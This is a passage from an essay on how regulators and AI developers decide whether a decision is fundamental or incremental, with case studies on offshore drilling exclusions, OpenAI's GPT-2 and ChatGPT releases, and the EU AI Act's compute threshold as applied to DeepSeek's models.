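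The hindsight objection holds for Macondo itself, since nobody could have picked it out of thousands of wells by reading its plan. But the objection fails for the class of wells it belonged to, because evidence about that class was available and could have been used in a simple comparison.

The exclusion was still in place in July 2023, more than a decade after the disaster, when six environmental groups used the Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition to Repeal the Categorical Exclusion* (2023) to ask the government to abolish it. Agency practice has changed more than the list of exclusions. When BP proposed exploratory drilling in another part of the Gulf in June 2026, the Service's successor, BOEM, assessed that particular site and issued a *Finding of No Significant Impact*.

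### The fear of lawsuits

Many critics of the Act think agencies usually make the opposite mistake. They say officials write an assessment where an exclusion would do, or a full statement where an assessment would do, for fear of being sued. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster construction, proposes widening the exclusions and requiring full statements for fewer actions. In the *Seven County* case, the Supreme Court also complained that hostile rulings had led cautious agencies to take longer and write more.

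Officials have an incentive to order an environmental impact statement when in doubt, whether or not that is best for everyone else. Opponents of a project can sue an agency for studying it too little, but they have no reason to sue it for studying too much. The delay from an unnecessary statement harms the applicant and whoever would have used the railway or the power line, not the official who ordered it.

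It is harder to say how often this changes the classification. Agencies exclude about 95 per cent of actions, so they don't over-classify everything, though most of those actions are minor ones that nobody would litigate. Agencies also seem to prepare about five assessments for every full statement. Even if every statement began as an assessment, at least four in five assessments must have ended with a finding of no significant impact. Some of these were probably unnecessary. Others resolved a real doubt about whether the harm would be significant, or prompted the agency to change a project so that it no longer was. The totals don't show how many assessments were unnecessary. They also don't show how often agencies pad a study without moving it to a higher level, which was the complaint the Court emphasised.

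Offshore drilling suggests that the direction of the error depends on who is likely to sue. Off Alaska, where native villages and environmental groups had repeatedly sued the government, the Service wrote assessments of exploration plans. In the central Gulf, where the oil industry employs many people and no court had reviewed the practice, it used the exclusion. Other explanations are possible, since far less drilling had taken place off Alaska, conditions there are harsher, and Congress had given the Gulf some exemptions in 1978. But if the threat of lawsuits makes agencies careful, it does so where opponents are organised, which may not be where the danger is greatest. Etzioni had made much the same complaint about policy by bargaining.

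After *Seven County*, opponents will find it harder to win a case by arguing that a study was too thin. Agencies should therefore have less reason to over-classify. They will also have less reason to re-examine an old exclusion that nobody has challenged.

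## The releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022

OpenAI seems to have mistaken an incremental decision for a fundamental one with GPT-2, and to have made the opposite mistake with ChatGPT. In February 2019, when it was still mainly a research lab, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing program, for fear of misuse. It released the full version nine months later, and little harm followed. In November 2022 it put ChatGPT online so quietly that some of its own staff missed the launch, and a million people signed up within five days. Calling either decision a mistake, however, assumes that we know what would have happened if OpenAI had decided differently.

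### Withholding GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that can write whole pages by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

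OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses of GPT-2 that the company feared: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model. It called this decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

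Critics disagreed about whether OpenAI should have withheld the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, while another article there urged OpenAI to publish. EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and objected to hints of danger without evidence. Much of the press coverage was about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI had not used in its announcement.

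OpenAI then released the model in four sizes. The last column shows the average credibility score, out of 10, that people in a Cornell University survey gave each version's text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

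OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the nine months as a staged release that began in February. But in February OpenAI announced no stages and said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the staged release in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described that August as a revision of its stance. The report makes the release look more planned than it was. The change was closer to reclassification, since by May OpenAI believed that many others could already train a model as good as the second version.

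### Looking for misuse

Between releases, OpenAI's staff monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues grouped potential misusers by skill into curious amateurs, programmers who could build a spam tool, and state agencies and other well-funded groups. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. They thought the publicity around OpenAI's February warning had prompted this discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

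They could see much less of what skilled groups were doing. They knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and acknowledged that the lack of public evidence did not rule out misuse by a state.

Outside research gave some cause for concern. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* summarises an earlier Cornell survey in which 72 per cent of one group found GPT-2's fake news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked the best fakes. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate, but thought that a working system might need 99.9 per cent or more. A detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine text would make 50,000 false accusations on a website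 with a million genuine posts.

People could misuse GPT-2, and others would struggle to detect it. OpenAI released the full model anyway because it had found little sign that anyone was trying to misuse it, and because people were using the smaller versions for good purposes, such as completing code. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could.

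OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives a further reason, that the fourth and last version was only slightly more convincing than the third. The score, out of 10, rose by 0.65 between the second and third versions but by only 0.19 between the third and fourth. This is reasonable, though small steps between models can add up, as yearly budget rises do. Here the total rise from the second version to the fourth was 0.84 points, so comparing the last version only with the one before it probably hid little.

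### When nothing happens after a precaution

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" for GPT-2. This could mean either that the model was harmless or that OpenAI's precaution of delaying the full model's release had worked. The Verge's headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), makes the outcome look like a false alarm, which fits only the first explanation.

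How much one can learn from a quiet outcome depends on how good the precaution was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a one-in-five chance that publishing the full model in February would have led to serious misuse. Suppose also that holding it back had a 90 per cent chance of preventing that misuse. There are then two ways for nothing to happen. The model is harmless (probability 0.80), or it is dangerous and the precaution works (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18). Once nothing has happened, the chance that the model was dangerous is

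0.18 ÷ (0.80 + 0.18) ≈ 18 per cent,

which is hardly lower than the 20 per cent at the start. If holding the model back had only a 10 per cent chance of preventing the misuse, the figure becomes

0.02 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02) ≈ 2 per cent.

An organisation with excellent precautions learns almost nothing about whether it needed them from years without an incident. This complicates scoring past classifications, because a danger that people correctly flagged and then averted will look like a false alarm. Ball's warning about China raised the same doubt.

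There are good reasons to think that withholding the full GPT-2 model was a weak precaution. A state agency could have trained its own version, and most of the amateurs on the forums understood too little about the technology to do much with the full model. The precaution could still have affected programmers with skills between those of the two groups, who might have built a spam tool in February if the full model had been free to download. They could download it from November, and no large wave of GPT-2 spam became well known. By then, though, they also faced better detectors and a more suspicious public, and within a year there were better models to misuse.

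Releasing a model in stages reduces this problem, because each stage removes part of the precaution while the rest stays in place. OpenAI said in August that misuse of the third version could change its plan for the fourth. The two versions produced almost equally convincing text, so the lack of visible misuse that autumn was fairly good evidence about the full model. Withholding everything for nine months would have provided no such evidence.

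"False alarm" is probably right as a judgement about immediate danger, but OpenAI was not necessarily wrong to be careful in February, when it could not tell how quickly other labs would catch up. Because of the delay, outsiders lost some months of research and OpenAI faced some ridicule, but publishing the weights would have been irreversible.

The label fits less well if "fundamental" has Etzioni's meaning, because the decision did influence later ones. OpenAI had said in February that it wanted to start a debate about publication norms. By August the developers of GROVER, a similar model that writes fake news, had adopted a staged release, as had the AI company Hugging Face. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* described OpenAI's delay as an attempt to buy time and proposed, among other things, that outsiders audit models during staged releases. *The Gradient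 of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats GPT-2 as a leading example of staged release. It also describes how the method failed in 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### The "low-key research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview, free for the time being, and "the latest step" in a policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use. A release that a company sees as one step in a series is easy to regard as incremental.

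OpenAI staff guessed how many people would use ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that most answers in an internal poll were between 10,000 and 50,000, and that colleagues called a suggestion of one million wildly optimistic. An article in The Atlantic, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2023), instead describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The Atlantic article also reports that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

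Most of these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when surprise had become part of the company's legend, and people may have exaggerated. But OpenAI's actions at the time support them. It had too few computers ready, and the site kept failing. Nick Turley, who ran the product, told BG2Pod that ChatGPT was free because it was a demonstration that the team planned to wind down after a month. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports testimony from Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the launch, that the directors learned of it from social media. A company would be unlikely to treat a decision this way if it considered the decision fundamental.

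Outsiders also failed to recognise ChatGPT's importance on the day of its release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* presented it as part of an existing series, and the rumours were about the next model. According to Business Insider, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

The staff had sound technical reasons for this. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 adjusted to hold a conversation, and GPT-3.5 had finished training early that year. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people involved. Jan Leike, who led work on making models do what users want, pointed out that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, an interface for programmers. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial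 difference between the models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, recalled that "we didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". OpenAI and outside groups tested it for harmful answers and found none that GPT-3.5 did not already produce.

Earlier chatbots had also done badly. OpenAI had demonstrated one at a Microsoft conference that year and attracted almost no interest. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released Galactica, a chatbot for scientists, and withdrew it within days because it made up research. According to a Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved its chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised tools, and revived it in November when those failed to catch on inside the company.

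On the night before the launch, some people doubted whether ChatGPT was good enough. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's head of research, recalled in a podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

### What followed

ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, ten times the highest guess in the betting pool. It had more than 30 million users after two months, according to The Verge. A widely quoted estimate by the bank UBS was much higher, at 100 million monthly users in January 2023. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024, according to The Verge, and 700 million in August 2025, according to Lenny's Newsletter.

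OpenAI's funding and revenue also grew. By March 2023 the company had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft, and by the end of 2024 ChatGPT was bringing in about $4 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in court in May 2026 that the company had raised about $175 billion in total, according to the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto. He also said that after ChatGPT "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and to serve the public.

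Google treated ChatGPT as a "code red" threat. Within a few months, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced Bard. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, quoting The Atlantic, credits ChatGPT with making the chatbot the main way people use language models.

Some later decisions were as casual as the launch. OpenAI introduced subscriptions in February 2023 because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use ChatGPT. Turley set the price at $20 a month after posting a short questionnaire to users on Discord, and many other companies copied that price. In an interview excerpted by Willison, Turley wondered whether the low price had "erased a bunch of market cap", and said that the team had made many consequential decisions very quickly.

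OpenAI reclassified ChatGPT gradually. Turley remembers thinking on the first day that the usage dashboard was broken, on the third that the craze would fade, and on the fourth that ChatGPT would change the world. At the company's Christmas party a few weeks later, Altman still expected interest to die down. By then, winding ChatGPT down after a month was hardly a practical option. OpenAI could have switched it off at any moment, but that would have meant abandoning millions of users and a lead over Google.

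### What OpenAI could have known

A rule based only on capability would require a full study of any release whose model is much more capable than those the public can already use. It would have flagged the full GPT-2, which was more than ten times the size of its predecessor, but not ChatGPT, because programmers could already use models with nearly the same benchmark scores. OpenAI's staff seem to have reasoned roughly this way about risk in 2022. Schulman thought ChatGPT should be ready to release as long as it was more truthful and safer than the language models already available.

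Better measurements would not have made the rule work. The formal capability tests that developers later adopted could have measured ChatGPT more exactly, but they would have confirmed that it was similar to related models. If anything, its answers to Sutskever's ten questions suggested that it was not impressive enough to launch. Chen's explanation is that people who build models get used to them and forget how they look to someone who has never tried one.

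The large changes were in price and ease of use, and OpenAI knew about both before the launch.

| | Full GPT-2, February 2019 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability compared with public models | Much greater | About the same |
| Price to the user | Free, but users need their own computers | Free, where the API charged for use |
| Skill needed | Programming | Typing |
| Could OpenAI withdraw it? | No, once it published the weights | Yes, at least at first |
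| Public response | Unknown | Unknown |

A rule that flagged any release making a capability available to many more people, through a lower price or a simpler interface, would have flagged ChatGPT. OpenAI could have drawn this rule from its own earlier writing. In May 2019 it listed ease of use as a factor in deciding which size of GPT-2 to release. That November, Solaiman and colleagues warned that "easy-to-use interfaces can enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors", and added that it was hard to predict when this would happen. They were thinking of spam and fake news, but the same reasoning applies to using a model for homework and office memos.

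The rule would also have raised false alarms. In May 2019 a programmer, Adam King, built Talk to Transformer, a web page where anyone could try GPT-2, and little changed. Galactica also had a free public demonstration. But launches like these are rare enough for a company to study each one for a week or two, and the reviewers need not recommend delay. For ChatGPT, they might have advised OpenAI to inform the board and to avoid launching just before the holidays. Turley has said he would not have chosen that date if he had known how big ChatGPT would be.

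The rule also doesn't predict how many people would use ChatGPT. OpenAI had shown the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, recalls that about 10 per cent of them used it every day. Two were company founders who kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. Even if the testers had been strangers chosen at random, five daily users out of 50 would mean the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent. They were far from random, and Turley was emailing every one of them each day to ask how it was going.

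More importantly, the test measured only whether people who tried ChatGPT would keep using it. Total use also depended on how many people tried it, which depended on strangers posting screenshots. If 10 per cent of those who tried it used it daily, 50,000 people trying it would produce 5,000 daily users, while 100 million would produce 10 million. OpenAI could not have learned which of these to expect from any test on 50 friends.

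OpenAI could have learned more by first admitting a few thousand strangers and watching whether they brought in others. Its staff would probably reply that the research preview was this kind of experiment, and that they learned more from it than from any amount of discussion. They have a point, but an experiment limits the harm of a wrong guess only if it stays small. OpenAI had set no limit on the number of users, so use was limited only by accident, when the servers were overloaded.

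### If another chatbot had come first

Calling ChatGPT a miss also assumes that its launch caused what followed, but some of it might have happened anyway. Some of the team worried that competitors would release chatbots first, and Altman wanted to get ahead of one of them. OpenAI was already developing GPT-4, and some staff wanted to wait and build the chatbot on that. If OpenAI had waited, the public might have reacted the same way to a better chatbot in the spring of 2023.

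How quickly Microsoft and Google followed is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Their speed suggests that they had much of the technology ready, but they were responding to ChatGPT, and Google might otherwise have kept its chatbot in the laboratory for another year. A large public response was not guaranteed either, given how Galactica had fared.

If OpenAI had waited to release ChatGPT, popular chatbots would most likely have arrived some months later, perhaps with a different company in the lead. The decision to launch was plainly fundamental for OpenAI, because its revenue, fundraising and need for computers all grew out of being first. It may have had much less effect on whether the world had popular chatbots by 2024.

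The hindsight argument assumes that a decision's consequences eventually become known. But those consequences are the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the decision. Observers can see what followed the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT, but not what would have followed if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full in February 2019 or had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. Classifying the two decisions as fundamental or incremental is easier afterwards than in advance, but it still requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

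## The European Union's computing threshold and DeepSeek's models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number before training begins. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of that amount to train. The next month it released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

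### How the Act classifies models

The EU's governments and Parliament agreed on the Act in December 2023, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

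The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the number of people the model reaches, or from foreseeable harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nobody can observe the capabilities or impact of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities until someone shows otherwise, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

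Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates a model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, which enforces these rules. If it is under, the developer has to keep counting, because later training adds to the total. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer could in good faith estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

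A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and meet the extra obligations while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

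The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider. The list, as given in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Later items include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

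Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a model trained with an unremarkable amount of compute will seldom have both an unusually large number of parameters and an unusually large training dataset. Benchmark results and reach are much more likely to identify a model that the threshold has missed, but before training a developer can only forecast them.

### DeepSeek-V3's compute

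For many language models, one can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

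DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the active number at 37 billion. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 33 per cent of the threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines offer the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter takes part every time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, advise counting only active parameters in a mixture of experts.

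The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware use, which multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, they would have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips training language models usually achieve 20 to 60 per cent of their peak, which gives 2 to 6 × 10²⁴. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which can double a chip's speed and so raises the range to between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. A regulator who knew only how long the chips had run could not have been certain that V3 was under the threshold, though DeepSeek's published parameter and token counts make it fairly clear that it was.

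### What followed R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, publishing the weights and offering the model in a free app. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) rates R1's reasoning on a par with that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which was then among the best available. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent that day, the largest one-day loss of market value any company had suffered.

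Investors apparently feared that developers would need far fewer chips. Many cited a training cost of under $6 million, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier in its report on V3. That figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. The fear did not last, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

The obligations began six months after R1's release, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, so no official misclassified R1 at the time. One can still ask how the threshold would have classified R1, and whether that would have been a miss.

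The fall in Nvidia's shares is poor evidence of a systemic risk. The AI Act does mention a "significant impact on the Union market", but a fall in an American chipmaker's share price is very different from the harms to health, security and rights that the Act lists. A cheap, harmless model could have had the same effect on share prices.

Some evidence is available on the risks the Act does target. Researchers at Cisco, a network equipment maker, tried 50 harmful requests on R1 that January, and it refused none. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's downloadable models at the time, complied with 96 per cent, so R1's weak safeguards were not unusual for a model of its kind. Nobody has publicly traced a disaster to R1, but as with GPT-2, some doubt remains because DeepSeek can't see what people do with the copies they download.

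R1 looks much more like a miss under the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. It could match one of the most advanced models of its day, and compute is supposed to indicate that level of capability. The Commission could have designated it on those grounds if the rules had been in force. R1 also influenced later decisions, at least at OpenAI. Within two weeks of the release, Sam Altman conceded that the company had been wrong about open models, and in August it published the weights of two models.

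The classification matters a good deal for a model like R1. The Act exempts developers from several documentation duties if they publish a model's weights under a free licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer below the threshold can therefore have the lightest duties when it publishes weights, a step it can't undo. One argument for the exemption is that outsiders can examine an open model themselves, but they can do so only after its release.

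### Whether R1 was a new model

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, R1 would probably count as the same model as V3, even though DeepSeek gave it a new name. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. The developer adds the later compute to the model's total and has to keep its risk assessment up to date.

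Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went into training after V3's main run, which would make the total 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.8, or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Figures that DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025 suggest a smaller addition of 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 had taken. On either estimate, R1 is below half the threshold.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even on the higher estimate, R1's extra training took about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an outside company that had turned V3 into R1 would have had no obligations for the result.

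The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model's abilities or risks significantly. It admits that few modifications are that large now, and describes the rule as mainly for the future. Judging by R1, much less training can be enough. Like yearly limits on budget rises, the rule also allows small increases to add up. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent to a model's training compute, none would pass a third, but the final model would have taken about twice the compute of the original.

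### How well compute predicts capability

Developers have to reserve chips and money before a large training run, so they can know the compute in advance. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be reasonably sure of exceeding the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins. Outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the model. Developers also can't easily get around the threshold by training less, because that usually makes the model worse. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text, a relationship that researchers describe with scaling laws.

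Training compute is a much weaker predictor of any particular skill, and better algorithms are among several developments that have weakened it further. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, between 11 and 12 times as much as V3. Yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports that V3 did better on most benchmarks when DeepSeek compared versions of the two models that had not yet received their final training. The threshold would flag Llama but not V3. These results are stronger evidence than any movement in the stock market that the threshold missed a model it should have caught, though they come from V3's developer.

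Efficiency was already improving fast when the EU settled on 10²⁵. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. By that estimate, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would have needed, a year later,

10²⁵ × 2^(−12/8) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is almost exactly what V3 took. The closeness is partly luck, since Epoch AI's range of 5 to 14 months for each halving gives anything from 1.9 to 5.5 × 10²⁴. But someone who knew the trend could have expected a model like V3 at about the time it appeared, without knowing which company would build it.

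Training after the main run has also become more valuable. Until recently it used very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage took about 1 per cent of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek then trained an experimental relative of R1 by rewarding it for correct answers, and the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent, according to the company's January 2025 paper. Training that uses little compute doesn't always help so much. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in another late stage to teach a version of Llama which answers people prefer, and its average score rose from 58 to 61.

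Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, makes the compute figure harder to interpret. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions, to train smaller models that other companies had published. One with 32 billion parameters reached 73 per cent on the same competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by rewards alone. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, which is probably generous, each pass through them took

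6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

less than a two-thousandth of V3's total. Under the guidelines, a developer doesn't have to count the compute that went into training the model it learns from. There are practical reasons for leaving it out, because a developer may have no idea how much compute a competitor's model took, and nobody knows how to divide the credit. But it allows a company to acquire expensive abilities that hardly show in its own total.

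A model can also do more computation when it answers. The accuracy of DeepSeek's experimental model rose from 71 to 87 per cent when it answered each question 64 times and gave the most common answer. This takes 64 times the computation per question but adds nothing to training compute. A developer, or a user who has the weights, can choose to do this long after a regulator has classified the model.

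Developers of the largest models also benefit from all these techniques, and Erben and colleagues observe that companies have tended to reinvest savings in bigger models. A threshold can therefore still identify most of the leaders, but it is much less useful for judging how capable the models just below it are.

### Raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, even though improving efficiency is an obvious reason to lower it. They argue that 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. V3 would have fallen even further below a threshold of 10²⁶. They also propose setting the threshold automatically at about a tenth of the largest known training runs, so that it keeps pace with the field. In December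 2024 those runs included Llama 3.1 405B's, a tenth of which is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 would have been much closer to that threshold, but probably still below it.

Governments have wanted a higher threshold for other reasons as well. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany hoped to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not promised a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.

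The EU did amend the Act that summer, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* lists among the main changes delays to the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category based on what people use AI for. The consolidated text of Article 51 from the same date keeps the 10²⁵ presumption.

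On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is nearly two people per model if there are 20 models to study, but fewer than one if there are 60. False alarms therefore use up scarce staff time at the Commission, whereas the imaginary organisation with a thousand decisions could always pay for another study.

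Two American states have set a higher threshold than the European Union's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Threshold | What it indicates | V3's compute compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU guidelines) | The model is probably general-purpose | 33 times as much |
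| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | The EU presumes systemic risk | 33% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | The model is a frontier model | 3.3% |

California also has a revenue test. Only developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies, have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York uses the same figure. Anyone with a company's accounts can apply this test in advance, and it spares small companies the cost of compliance. But it doesn't measure anything about the model. A start-up can train a very large model with investors' money before it has many customers. OpenAI earned far less than $500 million in the year before it launched ChatGPT, its most consequential release, so a revenue test would have put it in the lighter class at the time.

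### A filter for closer study

Defenders of the threshold usually argue that it need only pick out models for closer study. Erben and colleagues write that classification by threshold "does not need to be perfect", because the Commission can designate models that fall below it. This closely resembles Etzioni's two cameras, with the threshold as the wide-angle one.

The defence works well for false alarms. A developer whose large model turns out to be mediocre can present the model's benchmark scores and ask the Commission to remove it from the class. The developer and the Commission both have to do some work, but nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

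Misses are harder to correct, because someone has to notice a model that the threshold did not flag. The Commission or its scientific panel would need to watch smaller models too, with staff who are already busy with larger ones. Reach, the number of people who use a model, could help them choose which ones to watch. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Commission's research centre, which suggests using reach as an indicator of risk. That might have flagged R1 once its app became popular, but it would not have helped officials on the day of release.

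Comparing performance with compute would have worked sooner. Erben and colleagues suggest looking into any model that does unusually well for its reported compute, mainly to catch developers who under-report. The check would also find honest developers who have become much more efficient. DeepSeek published V3's size, training data and benchmark scores on 26 December 2024, almost four weeks before R1. An official could have used them to see that V3 was beating a model trained with more than eleven times as much compute.

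Four weeks is enough time to start asking what DeepSeek might build next, but it would have been too late to do much about V3, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights and scores at the same time.

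## Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests of a finished model are a better guide to its abilities than training compute, but they come after the developer has decided to train it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both have policies based on such tests. Each company specified in advance which abilities would be dangerous enough to require special safeguards. If a new model has one of these abilities, the company has to treat what would have been a routine upgrade as a major decision. Each company applies these rules to its own models and can rewrite the rules.

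### Anthropic's commitment to pause

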